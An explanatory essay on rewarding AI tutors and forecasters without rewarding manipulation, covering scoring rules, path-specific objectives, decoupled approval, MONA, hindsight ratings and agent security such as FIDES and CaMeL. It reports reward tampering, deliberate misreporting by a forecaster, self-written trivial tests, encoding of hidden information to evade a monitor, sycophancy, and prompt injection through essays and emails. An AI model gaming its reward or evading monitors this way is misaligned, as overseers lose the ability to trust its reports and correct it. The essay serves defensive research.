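Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner has a 10% chance of passing an outside exam without extra lessons and a 50% chance with them, and that the school gives the lessons if the tutor forecasts a chance below 30%. No single forecast is correct, because any forecast below 30% raises the chance to 50%, and any other forecast leaves it at 10%. Retraining never settles on a forecast either. If the tutor forecasts 10%, half its learners pass, so retraining moves the forecast to 50%. Then only a tenth pass, and retraining moves it back to 10%.

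If squared loss determines the tutor's reward, its best forecast is 0.3, which is just high enough to prevent the lessons. Without lessons, only 10% of learners pass, so the forecast is 20 percentage points too high, but its expected loss is 0.13. Any forecast that led to lessons would have an expected loss above 0.29.

The school could remove the jump by phasing the lessons out. All learners with a forecast of 0.2 or less would get them, and none with a forecast of 0.4 or more would. Between those cutoffs, a lottery would give lessons to a share of learners that falls steadily as the forecast rises. A forecast of 0.3 would then be correct, because half of these learners would get lessons and 30% would pass. But its expected loss is 0.21, while a forecast of 0.38 has an expected loss of about 0.18, even though only 14% of learners with that forecast would pass. The tutor would therefore still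 do better by misreporting.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how large such errors can be. With squared loss and two outcomes, the error in the best-scoring forecast is at most the steepness of the response multiplied by the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the phased scheme the steepness is 2 and the distance is 0.12, so the limit is 0.24, which equals the gap between 38% and 14%. The limit shrinks as the forecaster's influence weakens. It requires a smooth response, so it does not apply to the school's original cut-off.

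Oesterheld and colleagues also found that, with two outcomes, a different proper rule can make the error as small as anyone likes, but only if the stakes vary enormously. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents for the same error near 1/2. A model trained with such a rule might learn very little about learners whose chances are about even. With three outcomes, such as fail, pass and distinction, no proper rule can make the error that small.

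### Forecasting both cases

The school could instead ask the tutor for a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of passing without lessons and the chance with them. The correct answers are 0.1 and 0.5 whatever the school decides, so a correct forecast exists again. The conditional forecast is also more useful, because the school can give lessons to the learners who would benefit from them.

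Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, set out when this works. Once the school has made its decision, the chance of passing must no longer depend on the forecast. That holds if the forecast affects the result only through the decision, and nothing unrecorded affects both the decision and the result. It fails if learners see their forecasts and become discouraged, or if teachers combine the forecast with their own impression of who is keen, because the forecast then changes which kinds of learner receive each decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that, unless the causal diagram rules out such extra routes, someone who knows only the diagram cannot be sure that a correct forecast exists.

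Even when a correct forecast exists, ordinary scoring rules may not reward it, because the school sees only what happens with lessons or what happens without them, never both. Suppose the school gives lessons whenever the tutor forecasts that they would help. If the tutor reports a 0.1 chance of passing without lessons and 0.5 with them, the learner gets lessons and the tutor's expected loss is 0.25. If it reports 0.1 for both cases, the learner gets no lessons and the expected loss is 0.09. The tutor therefore lowers its expected loss by 0.16 by falsely forecasting that lessons won't help, and nobody can check that forecast because the lessons never take place. Of every 100 such learners, 40 who would have passed with lessons fail. The tutor's record still looks perfect, because it forecast a 10% pass rate and 10% passed.

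A false forecast can score better than a correct one even when the school does check it. Suppose the school gives lessons to anyone whose forecast *without* lessons is below 0.2. The correct forecast of 0.1 triggers the lessons and a loss of 0.25. A forecast of 0.2 prevents the lessons, so the school checks it against the result without them. It is ten percentage points too high, but its expected loss is only 0.10.

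Boeken and colleagues base their impossibility result on the same idea. Under squared loss, as under the logarithmic score, a slightly wrong forecast about a predictable case can score better than a correct forecast about an unpredictable one. For any scoring rule with that property, some way of making decisions will reward misreporting, even if the school always leaves some chance of either decision. A solution therefore has to restrict how the school decides or change what it rewards.

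### Randomising some decisions

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant is unlikely to mark. To prevent this, the assistant must give every question some chance of being marked, and divide the mark by that chance so that less likely questions count for more when they are marked.

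For the school, this means following the forecasts for a random 90% of learners and doing the opposite for the other 10%. The school then divides each learner's loss by the probability of the decision it made for that learner. The table shows the tutor's expected loss per learner.

| How the school decides and scores | Honest forecasts (0.1 and 0.5) | Denying that lessons help (0.1 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
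| Always follows the forecasts | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Follows them 90% of the time | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Follows them 90% of the time and divides the losses | 0.34 | 0.50 |

If the school only randomises, the false forecast still scores better than the honest one. With the division, the expected loss is the same as if the school could see what happened to every learner both with and without lessons, so the honest forecast scores best. This requires that the school know the probability of each decision and that the forecast affect results only through those decisions. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in a market where several experts forecast in turn, honest reporting is always the best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

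In a group of 1,000 learners who would all benefit, 100 would miss the lessons, which would lead to 40 more failures. Withholding lessons from only 1% would reduce that to four, but the school would then have to multiply those learners' losses by 100, and a few unusual results could dominate the tutor's score. The method does much less harm if lessons are already scarce. If the school has only 900 places for 1,000 learners, a lottery for the places creates the necessary comparison without depriving anyone of a lesson the school could have given.

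Randomising is harder to justify elsewhere. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) gives the example of a lender, who would sometimes have to refuse good borrowers and accept bad ones. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring experts on an observable proxy for the consequences of each option. For the tutor, this might be the results of similar learners at another school where only some had the lessons. The tutor's school could then follow the forecasts every time, but their usefulness would depend on how similar the two schools' learners were.

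### Paying for results as well as accuracy

Boeken and colleagues propose two remedies, one of which gives the forecaster a share in the success of the decision. The school might pay the tutor's operator 1 for every pass and nothing for a fail, plus an accuracy bonus of 0.3 × (1 − squared loss). If the tutor forecasts honestly, the expected payment is 0.5 for passes plus 0.225 for accuracy, or 0.725 in total. If the tutor denies that lessons help, the expected payment is 0.1 for passes plus 0.273 for accuracy, or 0.373 in total.

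The payment for passes gives the tutor a reason to guide the school to the better decision, and the bonus gives it a reason to forecast the result of that decision accurately. Without the bonus, the tutor could forecast a 90% chance of passing with lessons and lose nothing, since the school would give the lessons anyway. The proof assumes that the school chooses the option with the best forecast result and that the bonus is smaller than the true difference in value between any two options, which is 0.4 here. A school that doesn't know how much lessons help would have to guess how small to make the bonus.

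No learner misses a lesson under this scheme, but the assessor is now rewarded whenever a learner passes. That is harmless if its forecasts can influence results only through the school's decision. If the same system also teaches the learners or marks the exam, the reward gives it the auditor's conflict of interest. The school must also be able to put a value on each outcome, which is easy for an exam but much harder for a chatbot's conversations with people in distress.

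### Removing the reward for predictability

The other remedy keeps the payment tied to accuracy but subtracts *p*(1 − *p*), the part of the loss that depends on how predictable the learner is. Only (*q* − *p*)² remains, which is zero for a correct forecast in either case, so steering learners towards a more predictable result earns nothing. The school can't observe *p* for one learner, but it can estimate the remaining error from a group of *n* similar learners who had the same forecasts and the same decision. If a share *s* of them pass, the estimate is

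(*s* − *q*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The last term corrects for chance variation in a small group. If 11 of 20 learners pass after a forecast of 0.5, the estimate is 0.0025 − 0.0130, or about −0.01. A single estimate can be negative, but the estimates are right on average, even for groups of two.

This removes the gain from denying that lessons help but adds no penalty for it, because a forecast of 0.1 is correct for learners who get no lessons. Penalising the denial requires some randomising. If 10% of learners got the lessons anyway, the false forecast would raise the tutor's average loss per learner by 0.016 compared with honest forecasts. The school wouldn't need to divide the losses, but it would still give up 40 passes per 1,000 learners unless a shortage of places already forced it to hold a lottery.

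The school should also choose the groups before it sees the forecasts. If it grouped learners by forecast, it would reward only calibration, which a tutor can achieve by forecasting the class average for every learner.

### Competing forecasters

Randomising is unnecessary if two or more forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives each forecaster its score minus the average score of its rivals, so the final scores always sum to zero. The school then acts on the most favourable forecast for each option.

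Suppose two tutors both deny that lessons help. The school gives no lessons, and their scores cancel to zero. Either tutor could do better by reporting honestly that lessons raise the chance to 0.5. The school would then give the lessons. The honest forecast would have an expected loss of 0.25 and the false one 0.41, so the honest tutor would gain 0.16 and its rival would lose the same amount. Steering the school towards the more predictable case no longer helps a tutor, because it improves the rival's score equally.

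Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities and none can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the school picks the best option and has honest forecasts for it. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule can guarantee this unless it treats some outcomes as better than others, as a payment for passes does. So developers are unlikely to create this incentive by accident.

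Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the action the decision maker chose but less accurate across all eight actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Models trained to compete against a copy of themselves avoided both problems. Competition also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

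In the lessons example, this approach requires a second forecaster, and no learner has to go without help. But the forecast for learners without lessons would remain largely unchecked. Hudson shows that a decision maker who wants honest forecasts for other options can randomise among only the options it finds acceptable, so it never has to choose a disastrous one.

The assumption that forecasters share the same information is the most doubtful part of the theory. If one tutor knew far more than its rival about how learners do without lessons, it could expect a bigger lead over that rival if the school didn't give them, and it might again benefit from steering the school against them. Two copies of one model would have the same information, but they would also make the same mistakes. If both underestimated how much the lessons help, neither would have a reason to correct the other.

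### Training without feedback from deployment

The remedies so far assume a forecaster that will report whatever scores best. Developers can also try to avoid training such a forecaster. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes that the effects of deploying a model's predictions should never feed back into its training. The model could still predict what its own forecasts would cause, but nothing in training would favour forecasts for their effects. Developers also could not choose between saved versions of a model by their error after deployment under this proposal, which would rule out the outer selection loop that revealed hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

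Conditional forecasts suit this kind of training. Boeken and colleagues show that if the forecast affects results only through the decision, and each decision always has some chance of being made, fitting the model once to past records gives correct forecasts, and retraining doesn't change them. The proof assumes the model is flexible enough to fit the true probabilities. The school's records would give 0.1 and 0.5 whatever the tutor was forecasting at the time, whereas the tutor with a single forecast would keep switching between those two numbers. But if every learner in the records had lessons, the records would contain no evidence about how learners do without lessons.

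*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes another way to separate reward from influence. With a small probability, the system's answer is hidden from people and sent to an automatic checker. Only these hidden answers earn a reward, so the system gains nothing by influencing readers. If the school gives no lessons unless a forecast prompts it to, the rewarded forecast is 0.1, which correctly identifies a learner who needs help. When the school sees the forecast and gives the lessons, the learner's success doesn't count against the tutor. Hiding 5% of forecasts would leave 50 of 1,000 learners without lessons, and 20 more learners would fail as a result. The rewarded forecasts also wouldn't show whether lessons help.

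Fitting conditional forecasts to past results is probably the easiest of these options for the certifying tutor, especially if a lottery already decides who gets scarce lessons. But the results must come from an outside exam, because even a perfect scoring rule would count passes from leaked questions or generous marking as real.

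## Training the intervener so that it gains nothing by manipulation

A tutor, unlike a forecaster, has to change people to do its job, so developers can't protect learners by removing its influence. They have to reward some of its effects and ignore others, so that the tutor earns reward for the skill a lesson builds but none for lowering the learner's ambitions or making the learner more generous with ratings. Two proposals, from 2020 and 2022, describe how to do this, with tests in small simulated worlds. Since 2025, researchers have tried related methods on language models.

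### Delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Examples include a person's political beliefs and a learner's aims. Developers can't say how ambitious each learner ought to be, and a persuasive tutor could easily change how ambitious that learner is.

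A designer may also leave something out of a system's reward because another system relies on it as a measure. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare this to judges, who may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. A designer might leave an outside examiner's verdict on the learners out of the tutor's reward for the same reason.

Researchers can check whether a system has an incentive to control a variable by drawing a causal diagram that includes the system's action and its reward. The incentive exists if a path of arrows runs from the action, through that variable, to the reward. For the tutor, one such path runs through the learner's skill and another through the learner's aims. Leaving aims out of the reward formula doesn't remove the second path. A learner who has settled for easier work gets more answers right, so aims still affect the reward through the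 marks.

A path-specific objective removes the arrows that lead from the tutor's action into the learner's aims and keeps the rest. Let *S*(*a*) and *Z*(*a*) be the skill and the aims that follow from action *a*, and let *d* be a default action, such as teaching the agreed syllabus without comment on it. Then

ordinary reward = *R*(*S*(*a*), *Z*(*a*))

path-specific reward = *R*(*S*(*a*), *Z*(*d*)).

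Developers choose the default, estimate what the learner's aims would have been under it, *Z*(*d*), and score every action as if the learner had those aims. The tutor's action can't change *Z*(*d*), so the tutor gains nothing by changing the learner's aims. If aims also affect how hard the learner studies, *S*(*a*) has to assume the default aims too.

### The syllabus example

Suppose the tutor can either teach the syllabus the learner signed up for or talk the learner into an easier one. Its reward depends on marks and ratings. The numbers in this example are invented.

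| | Points through skill | Points through changed aims | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the agreed syllabus | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Talk the learner into an easier one | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The easier syllabus scores higher than teaching under the ordinary reward (10 to 7) but lower under the path-specific reward (2 to 6). The path-specific reward is calculated as if the learner still wanted the harder qualification, and easy lessons do little to help with that.

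The missing point in the first row is a drawback, because the tutor gets no credit when a good lesson makes the learner love the subject. But the tutor also has no reason to keep the learner's aims from changing. If a learner drops to the easier syllabus for their own reasons, the tutor can then teach towards their new aims.

The result depends on dividing the points correctly. If developers wrongly credited more than 4 of the 8 points to skill, the easier syllabus would win again.

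### Experiments and limits

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first tried the method in a small game about reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An agent trained on ordinary reward pushes the person into a river to get past. When the researchers treated the person's position as delicate, the short way counted as blocked whether or not the agent pushed, so the agent took the long way. It still used the short way if the person ended up in the river by accident.

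They then reused the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues. They treated readers' interests as delicate but let the system win loyalty by serving readers well. Over 100 runs, the path-specific version slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, looked effective at first but eventually led to more drift.

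Interests still drifted, though, even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated readers grew to like what they saw. Removing the incentive to change people protects them only if they are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them seldom do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare stability to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. A tutor might find that endless drill builds skill fastest and also puts learners off the subject. This could still happen under the path-specific reward, which only avoids encouraging it.

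Developers also need to choose the default carefully. They can simulate how the learner's aims would develop under a tutor they trust, assume a rule for how aims change on their own, or freeze the aims at their present values. Freezing is simplest but suits only aims that would hardly have changed without the tutor. If developers used the company's old tutor as the trusted one, and it already nudged people towards easy courses, they would be scoring the new tutor as though learners wanted easy courses.

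The hardest problem is measuring how much of a learner's result comes from skill and how much from aims. A trial that compared the two kinds of lesson would show only the totals, 7 and 10. To divide them, developers need to know how learners would do with the skill from one kind of lesson and the aims from the other, and no real learner is in that state. Experiments can in principle show this when everything happens in one step, but not over several lessons, because skill gained early affects both later marks, which should count, and later aims, which shouldn't. Developers then have to rely on a simulation or on assumptions they can't test.

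Deciding what is delicate is especially hard for a teacher, whose work is largely to change beliefs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a game in which one player knows a number and another bets on it. The informed player usually earns points when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more from a wrong bet. When training excluded every effect on the other player's decision, the informed player learned nothing, not even to report the number honestly. A tutor would also learn nothing if its developers treated all of a learner's beliefs as delicate, since knowing algebra involves having beliefs about algebra. The developers would have to separate those beliefs from others, such as beliefs about how good the tutor is.

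Sahbane and colleagues had more success with shielding, which checks each new strategy against a formal definition of deception and rejects those that meet it. Shielding found the best honest strategy in both of their games. But it needs a safe strategy to start from, and it tested every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

### Asking about an action the system did not take

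An older proposal protects the feedback itself, so it needs no model of the learner's aims. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the example of a personal assistant that trains on its user's satisfaction and can raise its reward by turning the user into someone who gives high ratings.

Under decoupled approval, the system independently samples two actions from its current strategy. It carries out one, and a supervisor rates how good the other would be. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating. The supervisor is supposed to judge each action's long-run value, so training doesn't add later rewards to the rating.

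Suppose a learner acts as the supervisor and would honestly rate a clear explanation 6 and flattery 2. Flattery also improves the learner's mood, which adds 5 to any rating given at that moment. In ordinary training, the explanation gets 6 and flattery gets 7, so the tutor learns to flatter. The table shows what happens with decoupled approval if the tutor currently flatters half the time.

| Action the tutor asks about | Rating if it has just explained | Rating if it has just flattered | Average |
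|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 6 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Flattery | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

The good mood raises both averages by 2.5, so explanation keeps its lead of 4 points.

This works because flattery adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues prove that, under this condition, their method changes the system, on average, as honest feedback would. They say the condition is too strong for many real settings, because some actions specifically raise their own ratings. Suppose flattery convinces the learner that good tutors give praise, which adds 5 to the rating of flattery and nothing to that of explanation. If the tutor flatters with probability *p*, flattery's average rating is 2 + 5*p*, which exceeds explanation's rating of 6 once *p* is above 0.8. A tutor that mostly explains would therefore improve, but one that already flatters more than 80% of the time would get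 worse.

The syllabus example also violates the condition, because a learner who has come to prefer the easier syllabus will give higher ratings only to easy lessons.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
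|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector sees tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval alone accounted for most of the improvement, and decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. With another learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector had fired in 98% of the episodes of an earlier agent that tampered, but the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Penalising a tutor for manipulation that a monitor can spot might likewise teach it subtler manipulation.

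These figures are averages over only two training runs. The approval also came from a network that had already learned from the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with human supervisors, who make mistakes.

### Rewarding one approved step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the approval and dropped the decoupling. Their method, which they developed at Google DeepMind and tested partly on language models, is called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It rewards each step for

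immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later,

and never for what happens afterwards. In the syllabus example, most of the 8 points from changed aims would come from high marks and ratings in later weeks. Those points would no longer reward the conversation in which the tutor talked the learner round. An overseer who cared only about pass rates might still approve of that conversation, so the overseer has to judge it by the learner's original aims.

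In one experiment, the model Gemini 1.5 Flash was like a tutor that sets its own exam. It wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward when the program passed those tests. A judge also rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs then did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, which used the same rewards for each step, the model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on the held-back tests.

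In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh woman and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor missed it. With MONA, nationality made no difference to the decisions. Filtering the messages between an assessor and an intervener may therefore fail to separate them if one reward trains both, because they may learn to pass information in a code that the filter misses.

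The hidden signals came back when the researchers based the overseer's approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewrite. Approval must therefore depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance, not on how it turned out. Relying on a clever forecaster can undermine this too. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, for example, traders might notice the coded nationality, expect a high reward and therefore endorse the rewrite.

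MONA doesn't prevent manipulation that takes only one step, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. A system still gains by misleading the overseer who approves its actions, so an AI tutor's students would be a poor choice of overseer. The method also rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. Its developers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

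Replacing a perfect overseer with a realistic one may be difficult. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reused one of the original test games, in which an agent can score twice by blocking a camera. With ordinary training, the agent used this trick 91.5% of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, it never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When a trained model gave the approval, the agent in the best run also avoided the trick but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent had probably not learned enough to do the task or to cheat.

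### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Sycophancy and over-optimistic advice need a different remedy. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate advice on the spot are rating their expectations, which the adviser has just influenced. Their method simulates what the person would do and what would follow, then asks for a rating in light of that outcome. The simulation can be inaccurate without rewarding deception, as long as the adviser's words can't affect the outcome it predicts for a given choice.

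They trained shopping chatbots both ways and tested them with 200 people. Right after the conversation, participants rated the two almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. Once participants learned whether their purchases met their needs, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first and 23% with the second. In a simulation of course advising, which is closer to a tutor's work, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction while making the advice less useful.

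Farquhar, Varma and colleagues object that rewarding outcomes also rewards any hidden series of steps that produced them. They consider approval in advance, as in MONA, safer for very capable systems. The better method for a tutor depends on what the tutor controls. If it mainly gives advice, the more likely danger is a misleading sentence, which feedback given in hindsight addresses. If it also writes the tests, it can gain more by planning ahead, so MONA becomes more useful.

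Liang and colleagues assume that what people want stays fixed, so hindsight doesn't solve the syllabus problem. A learner who switches to the easier syllabus and passes it may be sincerely pleased, and the tutor would receive all 10 points.

### Training on a learner that cannot change

Macina and colleagues trained their tutor on a simulated pupil that stayed the same throughout, which kept the pupil's aims from changing. They also measured the pupil's success rate on the test problem before the lesson, so the tutor couldn't make its teaching look better by lowering the starting point. This setup resembles a path-specific objective with the delicate state frozen.

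With training, the tutor's requests for the pupil to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, and its explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. But it stopped asking pupils to work independently, because each training conversation covered one problem and the benefits of independence come later. Encouragement stayed at about 2% because the reward did not favour it. The simulated pupil was also an imprecise measure of teaching. Models that gave away the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for competent tutors.

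Training the tutor with a more realistic simulated student could help. In a small chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) rewarded a tutor according to the move that a simulated student made after hearing its advice. Training with a simulator that had learned to behave like real students produced a better tutor than training with GPT-5.4 as the student, and the gains held up in a study with people. However, a realistic simulator may also copy people's weaknesses. If the simulated student responds to flattery, as some of the users simulated by Williams and colleagues did, the tutor can learn to flatter.

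### What each method needs to know

| Method | What developers need to know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | What is delicate, and how it would develop under a default action | Harmful side effects, or a wrong split between skill and aims |
| Decoupled approval | How good an action would be that the system didn't take | Actions that raise their own ratings in particular |
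| Short-horizon training with approval | Which steps look useful before anyone sees the results | Manipulation within one step, or approval that depends on outcomes |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | What would probably follow from a person's choice | Changes in what the person wants |
| A fixed simulated learner | How real learners respond to teaching | Anything the simulation leaves out, such as moods and long-term independence |

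Only the path-specific objective deals directly with the syllabus problem, and it needs the information that is hardest to get. A rough substitute is to reward the tutor for results on an outside exam in the syllabus the learner originally chose, and to ignore ratings. The tutor would then gain little by talking the learner into easier work. It would also be penalized when a learner switched for good reason, so the school would need to approve changes of syllabus and reset the target.

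None of these methods protects learners if the company then uses A/B tests to pick the version of the tutor with the highest ratings.

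## Building the separation into agent systems

A tutor with a well-designed reward could still leak exam questions if its software let it read them. Computer security specialists have worked on this kind of problem for more than fifty years, mostly by limiting what a person or program can access so that nobody has to rely on its good behaviour. The certifying tutor would probably be an agent, a language model that can call tools such as a database or a gradebook. Since 2025, researchers have adapted the older security rules to agents and measured how many tasks the agents fail to complete under those rules.

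### Three rules from computer security

The principle of least privilege gives each program only the access its job requires. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the idea to David Edwards of the US National Security Agency and recommended it for Multics, an early multi-user computer system. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, also defined the harder problem of confinement, which is to ensure that a borrowed program can use data but not release it. The tutor needs the syllabus and the learner's work, but it doesn't need the exam questions, so it should have no tool that opens them.

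Separation of duty divides a job so that nobody can complete a fraud alone. David Clark and David Wilson made it central to their 1987 model of commercial security, which they contrasted with the military concern for secrecy. When a company buys goods, one employee places the order, another records the delivery and a third pays the invoice, so getting the company to pay for goods that never arrived requires collusion. In the tutor's case, whoever marks the exam should neither teach the student nor issue the certificate.

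The Chinese Wall policy comes from finance, where an analyst with inside information about one company must not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a formal model. All the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any dataset. An analyst who has read Oil Company A's files may still open a bank's files, but not Oil Company B's. Permission depends on what the analyst has already read, which a fixed list of permissions doesn't record.

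Information can also cross the wall when people write to files. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and a colleague can read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's figures into the bank's files, the colleague can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid people to write to one company's dataset while they can read another company's confidential data. Only "sanitised" information, which doesn't reveal the company it came from, may move freely. They also apply the wall to each person rather than to each program, because otherwise an analyst could open competing files by using two programs.

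For the tutor, the exam questions and the teaching records would form one conflict-of-interest class. An agent or employee who had read the questions couldn't teach, and one who had read the teaching records couldn't mark. A class with two datasets needs at least two people or agents, so this rule is enough to prevent a single agent from doing both jobs.

### Labels that follow the data

Permissions control who opens a file but not where its contents go afterwards. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to everything made from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that does this for agents. Each label lists who may read the data and records whether its source is trusted. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who could read both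 may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece was. For example, if the examiner and the registrar may read a question, and the tutor and the registrar may read a lesson note, then only the registrar may read a document that draws on both.

These systems are mainly meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads during another task. Learners could try the same thing by ending an essay with an instruction to award full marks.

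Labels are hard to use with a language model because anything in its context may influence anything it writes. After the model reads one untrusted email, all its later output would need to be labeled untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in a variable and showing the planner, the model that chooses the next action, only the variable's name. To get information about the contents, the planner can query a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. It can also restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options, so that a hidden instruction can pass very little to the planner. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy and blocks any call that violates it.

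Google DeepMind's CaMeL makes a similar division but fixes the plan in advance. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program that sets out every step. A quarantined model handles the untrusted data, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking where each value came from. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new step.

### What the labels cost

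Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office tasks and a set of prompt-injection attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against any agent whose labels the system checked. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Type of task | No checks | Checks, with all data visible to the planner | Checks, with untrusted data hidden (FIDES) |
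|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Hiding the data let the agent complete some of the tasks it had failed because of checking, except in travel, where the policy blocked little and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the other failures were intentional, since many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy exists to prevent.

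Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that agents using it perform comparably to less protected ones, while *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this kind reduce performance by up to 30% on AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent figures, from teams of agents given 112 multi-step professional tasks. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss is therefore shrinking as models improve, but it is still substantial.

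Kolluri and colleagues trace part of the loss to planners that don't know the rules and so attempt actions the rules don't allow. Their agent, Prudentia, sees the labels and policies and takes them into account when planning. With the model o3-mini, it completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person to approve anything, compared with 50% for FIDES. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24% without approval. Fewer requests are safer as well as more convenient, because people who receive too many start approving them without reading them.

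These office tasks are a poor guide to how much labels would hinder a tutor. Teaching depends heavily on what the learner writes, so a plan fixed in advance would suit it badly. But the tutor could read the learner's work freely if its only action was to reply to that learner, since a hidden instruction could not then trigger a more powerful tool. An examiner needs to change records, but it follows the same steps for every paper, so it can work well from a fixed plan. Labels could therefore hinder tutors and examiners less than they hindered agents in the office experiments, though only a trial with real lessons would show this.

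### A tutor in separate parts

The design below is a proposal. Researchers have built and tested some of its parts in other settings, but none of these experiments covered the whole design.

- The examiner is the assessor. It can open the exam questions and the learner's answers, but not the teaching records.
- The tutor is the intervener. It can open the syllabus, its own notes and the learner's exercises, but not the exam questions or the marks.
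- The registrar is an ordinary program with no language model. It starts each stage, moves the files and issues the certificate.
- An outside organisation keeps a log of every score, release and request to read restricted data.

The examiner and the tutor have separate memories and tools, and every file has a list of permitted readers. Results go only from the examiner to the registrar and then to the learner, and nothing from the tutor reaches the examiner.

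Suppose a learner called Maya enrols. Before her first lesson, the examiner gives her an entry test. She scores 46 out of 100, and the examiner forecasts a 40% chance that she will pass the course. The registrar seals both numbers by storing them in a file the tutor can't read and sending the file's fingerprint to the outside log. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Because there are only 101 possible scores and few likely forecasts, someone could calculate the fingerprint of every combination and look for a match. To prevent this, the examiner adds a long random number to the file before the registrar seals it.

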